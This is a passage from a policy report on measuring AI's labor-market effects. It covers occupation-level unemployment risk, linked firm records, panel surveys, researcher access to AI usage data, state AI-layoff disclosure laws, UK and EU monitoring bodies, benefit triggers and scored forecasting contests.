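Frank (2023), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Shatters Models of AI and Labor*, a brief for the Canadian parliament by the first author of the 2019 paper, argued that researchers compare exposure scores with employment and wages mainly because those figures are available. In his account, AI first changes the skills a job requires. Workers who can't adapt may then quit or lose their jobs, and those who can't find new ones may claim unemployment benefits. Total employment can hide these steps. Suppose two occupations each shrink from 100 workers to 90 in a year:

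| | Occupation A | Occupation B |
|---|---|---|
| Workers at the start | 100 | 100 |
| Hired | 5 | 15 |
| Quit or retired | 15 | 15 |
| Laid off | 0 | 10 |
| Workers at the end | 90 | 90 |

In A, people looking for work bear the cost, while in B ten people lose jobs they had. Frank wants governments to record where people leave jobs, whether they quit or the employer dismissed them, and why. The main US survey of hiring and departures, he notes, doesn't report occupations. He also proposes measuring the risk of unemployment in each occupation, which one could calculate as:

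Risk = new benefit claims from the occupation's former workers / people employed in the occupation

If everyone laid off claims benefits, the risk is 10 percent in B and zero in A. Benefit offices often hold claimants' employment histories, so governments could calculate this risk from records they already have. California's tracker of unemployment claims is a step toward this. But a zero for A doesn't mean that AI had no effect there. Why someone left a job is also harder to record than the fact that they left. A paralegal who has little research work left may resign before anyone lays her off, and her employer would truthfully report that she quit.

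To connect departures with AI, researchers also need to know which employers use it. At a Senate hearing in July 2026, Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus think tank proposed linking firms' answers to business surveys with their hiring and pay records. She also asked lawmakers to add occupations to the wage records that employers report, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026). The Danish study of chatbot use shows that linking surveys to records is feasible, at least in a country with detailed government records. Adding occupations would require US employers to classify every worker they report, and some would put the same job under different codes.

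With linked records, a researcher could compare paralegal employment at law firms that adopted AI with employment at similar firms that didn't. But as *Position* notes, labor shortages and rising wages can lead firms to invest in AI. If a firm buys AI because it can't find paralegals, its records will show paralegal numbers falling around the time it adopted AI, and the shortage will look like an effect of AI. Records from several years before adoption would help by showing whether the decline had already begun.

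### Asking the same workers again

Neither payroll nor benefit records show what people do at work. Ideally, researchers would follow workers' tasks, AI use, skills and output over time, but *Position* acknowledges that such data rarely exist in full. The German and British task surveys question new people each round, so a change in the average may mean that workers' tasks have changed or that different people now hold the jobs.

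Suppose a city has 100 paralegals. Twenty are specialists who each do 20 hours of research a week, and the other 80 each do 7.5 hours, so the average is 10. If the specialists leave, a new sample will show an average of 7.5 hours, as though everyone had cut their research by a quarter. A survey that re-interviewed the same people would show that the 80 still do 7.5 hours. If it also followed the specialists, it could show where they went.

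Returning to the same people also makes small changes easier to detect. If a share p of workers do a task, and n workers answer in each of two rounds, the standard error of the change is roughly:

SE = √(2 × p × (1 − p) × (1 − r) / n)

Here r is the correlation between a person's answers in the two rounds, and it is zero if the survey draws new people each time. In the earlier example of two separate samples of 71 paralegals, a change would have to be about 16 percentage points to distinguish it from chance. If the same 71 people answer both times and r is 0.75, about 8 points are enough. A survey that draws new people each time would need four times as many respondents to match that precision.

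Such a survey is expensive because its staff have to find people who have moved or changed jobs, and the people AI affected most may be the hardest to find. The staff also have to add new participants, or the sample will gradually include fewer young workers. It might be cheaper to add questions about AI and tasks to the Current Population Survey, which already interviews the same households repeatedly, though its sample contains few people in any one occupation.

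*Position* suggests using several imperfect sources, such as surveys, job advertisements, usage records and government data, and checking them against one another. This works only if the sources have different flaws. For example, if researchers match both job advertisements and chat records to O\*NET's task list, both will miss tasks that are not on it.

### Access to AI companies' records

Frank and his co-authors proposed in 2019 that researchers study résumés and job advertisements held by companies in a secure environment. The same arrangement could cover conversations with AI systems. Researchers would run their programs on the company's data and take out only totals large enough to conceal individuals. An outside team could then reclassify a sample of Claude conversations, or change the threshold above which a task counts as exposed, and see whether the ranking of occupations stayed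 the same.

Goodger and Wierzbicka (2026) want to require AI companies to give researchers access to usage data. Their account of a June 2026 workshop in Brussels, *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI's Impact on Jobs*, argues that only these companies can gather reliable usage data, and that the companies gain more from the assumption that AI is inevitable at work than from transparency. *Position* also considers voluntary disclosure unlikely, but recommends partnerships between companies, governments and universities, with methods that protect privacy.

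The objections to access are serious. A paralegal's conversation with Claude may contain a client's medical history, and removing names doesn't always conceal whose case it is. Competitors could also learn from usage data which industries a company's products serve best. A secure environment reduces both risks, but withholding small totals would remove figures for rare occupations and small regions. Confidentiality rules already limit the Census Bureau's state-level results in much the same way.

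Researchers could not tell from AI conversations alone what happened to jobs. To find out whether law firms that automate contract drafting employ fewer paralegals, they would have to link conversations to staff records, and the combined data would be even more sensitive. They could instead ask users for permission to link their employment records, much as Anthropic has already linked users' survey answers to samples of their sessions. But people who agree may differ from those who refuse.

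### What employers have to report

Some governments want employers to report whether AI has led them to cut jobs. In 2025 New York began asking businesses to disclose in their mass-layoff notices whether the layoffs were related to AI. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that a year later, no notice had cited it. Yet employers across the country cited AI for 142,393 job cuts between January and November 2026, or 21 percent of all the cuts counted by the firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas. The two figures cover different areas and kinds of announcement, but they suggest that what employers say about AI depends on the audience, since a firm may tell investors that AI is making it more efficient but tell the state that business is slow.

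Connecticut has required layoff notices to address AI since October 2026, and California will do so from July 2027. California's law applies when AI or other automated technology "wholly or substantially" causes the displacement, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). Employers will have to judge what counts as a substantial cause. The state will publish a summary of the reported displacement every quarter. California's Chamber of Commerce opposed the law, citing compliance costs and possible penalties. The law adds to employers' paperwork but leaves the existing coverage thresholds, 60-day notice period and penalties unchanged, according to the law firm Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*.

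Layoff notices also miss the drop in hiring, the main change that the US payroll study found among young workers. A firm that stops hiring young paralegals lays off nobody, so it has nothing to report. New York's AI Labor Information Act would cover such cases. Each year, publicly traded companies and businesses with more than 50 employees would report how many workers AI had displaced, how many hours and jobs it had added or removed, and how many positions they had left unfilled because of it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). The state legislature passed the bill in 2026. In early September, lawmakers were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to act, according to *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026). Giella's December article on state rules does not mention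 the bill.

Even for these reports, employers would have to say what they would have done without AI, which they may not know. Suppose a law firm buys an AI system, loses a client, and doesn't replace two of its 60 paralegals when they leave. It might report that AI left two, one or none of those positions unfilled, depending on how many it thinks it would otherwise have filled. Researchers could learn more from facts that firms know, such as when they adopted AI, for which tasks, and how many people they employed in each occupation before and after. They could then compare many firms instead of adding up employers' guesses.

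The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, still a bill in Congress in December 2026, would make private firms and federal agencies tell the Department of Labor when layoffs are related to AI, according to Giella. A second bill, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, would do more to improve measurement. Roll Call reports that it would add questions about AI at work to federal surveys, have the department monitor moves between affected jobs, and create benchmarks for which tasks AI may automate. Employers would also have to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff, but sharing data on how they use AI would be voluntary. The bill's sponsors introduced it in December 2025 and were still seeking support at the July hearing. At that hearing, Carol Rogers of the Indiana Business Research Center urged senators to set standard definitions. Without them, the new questions could produce adoption rates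 as hard to compare as the existing ones.

### Public research in Britain and Europe

Britain has set up an AI Economics Institute to study AI's effects on productivity, growth, employment and living standards, and how those effects differ between regions, generations and social groups. In November 2026 a member of parliament asked how the government was monitoring graduate and entry-level jobs. In its reply, recorded in UK Parliament's *Labour Market* (2026), the government cited an additional £23 million for the institute. It didn't mention a new survey or any power to obtain company data, so it is unclear whether the institute's researchers will have better evidence than others.

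Goodger and Wierzbicka want a European counterpart within the European Commission's employment directorate, with live dashboards instead of infrequent reports. So far the Commission has committed itself to an expert group that will develop scenarios and identify better tools for early warning. Participants in the Brussels workshop gave priority to four indicators:

- **Vacancies for junior staff.** These could reveal a hiring slowdown early, but firms also advertise less when business is bad.

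- **AI exposure and adoption in each occupation.** Exposure scores already exist, so the new information would be about adoption.

- **Changes in the structure of firms that result from AI.** A law firm might, for example, employ fewer juniors for each partner. Researchers would need linked records to measure this, and they would still have to show that AI was the cause.

- **The labor share of GDP, or the part of national income that goes to workers.** In the simple equation W = s × Y, this is s, the share of tasks that people do. In practice it also changes when industries grow or shrink, and it can't show which workers have lost out.

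The participants warned that these indicators differ greatly in reliability and in how clearly they can tie a change to AI. None of the four would record how an individual worker's tasks or skills change, the gap the 2019 paper put first.

### Acting before the data arrive

Better data will take years to collect. Meanwhile, the 2019 paper recommended that policymakers plan for resilience to unexpected outcomes. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* similarly argues for helping workers now, despite uncertainty about the pace and scale of job losses.

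Unemployment insurance is a good example, because it can help people whether or not anyone knows why they lost their jobs. According to *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026), Senate Democrats introduced a bill in October 2026 that would let benefits last 52 weeks when the unemployment rate reaches 8.5 percent, compared with up to 26 weeks now. The bill would also cover more kinds of workers.

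The policy still needs data for its trigger. Suppose unemployment doubles from 3 to 6 percent among the quarter of workers most exposed to AI and stays the same for everyone else. The overall rate rises by only 0.75 points. If the overall rate started at 4.5 percent, unemployment in the exposed group would have to rise by 16 points to bring it to 8.5 percent. Layoffs among office workers could therefore be severe without triggering extended benefits for anyone. Frank's measure of unemployment risk by occupation, broken down by place, would allow a more precise trigger.

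Retraining requires much more information, because officials have to choose which skills to teach. The 2019 paper suggested that human resources might suit displaced paralegals, since the two occupations share many skills. But if AI reduces demand for those shared skills, paralegals could spend a year training for another shrinking occupation. Before funding such a program, officials would want to know how many paralegals have moved into human resources, what they earned afterwards and whether employers were still hiring. Officials could reasonably improve income support now and start small retraining programs that track what happens to participants.

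### Forecasts that anyone can score

*Position* proposes treating the prediction of AI's effects on work as a core problem for machine learning. Labor market specialists would choose the outcomes to predict, such as employment in each occupation or the time people spend on each task. Teams would then make forecasts from the same data, and the organizers would score them as the results came in. Machine learning has advanced on other problems through shared tests such as ImageNet, a collection of labeled pictures for testing image recognition.

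The paper recommends scoring rules that penalize overconfidence, such as the Brier score:

Score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability a forecaster gave to an event, and o is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose two forecasters estimate the chance that each of ten occupations will shrink by more than 5 percent. The first says 90 percent for every occupation, and the second says 60 percent. If six of them shrink that much, the first forecaster's average score is 0.33 and the second's is 0.24. The second scores better because 60 percent matches the share of occupations that shrank that much.

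*Position* argues that forecasts are needed even if markets will adjust, because firms deciding whether to buy AI and workers deciding what to learn already rely on forecasts, often sensational ones. That is a good reason to check how accurate forecasts turn out to be. It is harder to find a method that stays accurate, because the relationship between AI and jobs may change as AI improves, and a method that won one forecasting contest could fail in the next. Past forecasts also suggest that a new method should at least predict better than extending recent trends in a straight line, which is a demanding standard.

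*Position* suggests using language models to simulate workers and firms in conditions that have no precedent, mainly as a way to generate and test hypotheses. Researchers have already simulated whether 8.4 million people in New York City would take part in the labor force, and checked the overall results against official statistics. But simulated workers may behave as the model's training text suggests people behave, and matching today's statistics doesn't show that they would respond realistically to a technology nobody has used yet.

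Forecasting contests would need better data too. A single recession could shrink most of ten occupations at once and make pessimistic forecasters look skilled, so employment in those occupations doesn't provide ten independent tests. Even a correct employment forecast wouldn't show whether AI had replaced workers or made them more productive while demand stayed flat. To distinguish the two, organizers would also have to score forecasts of tasks, such as how many hours paralegals will spend on research, and they can't do that until someone regularly measures those hours.
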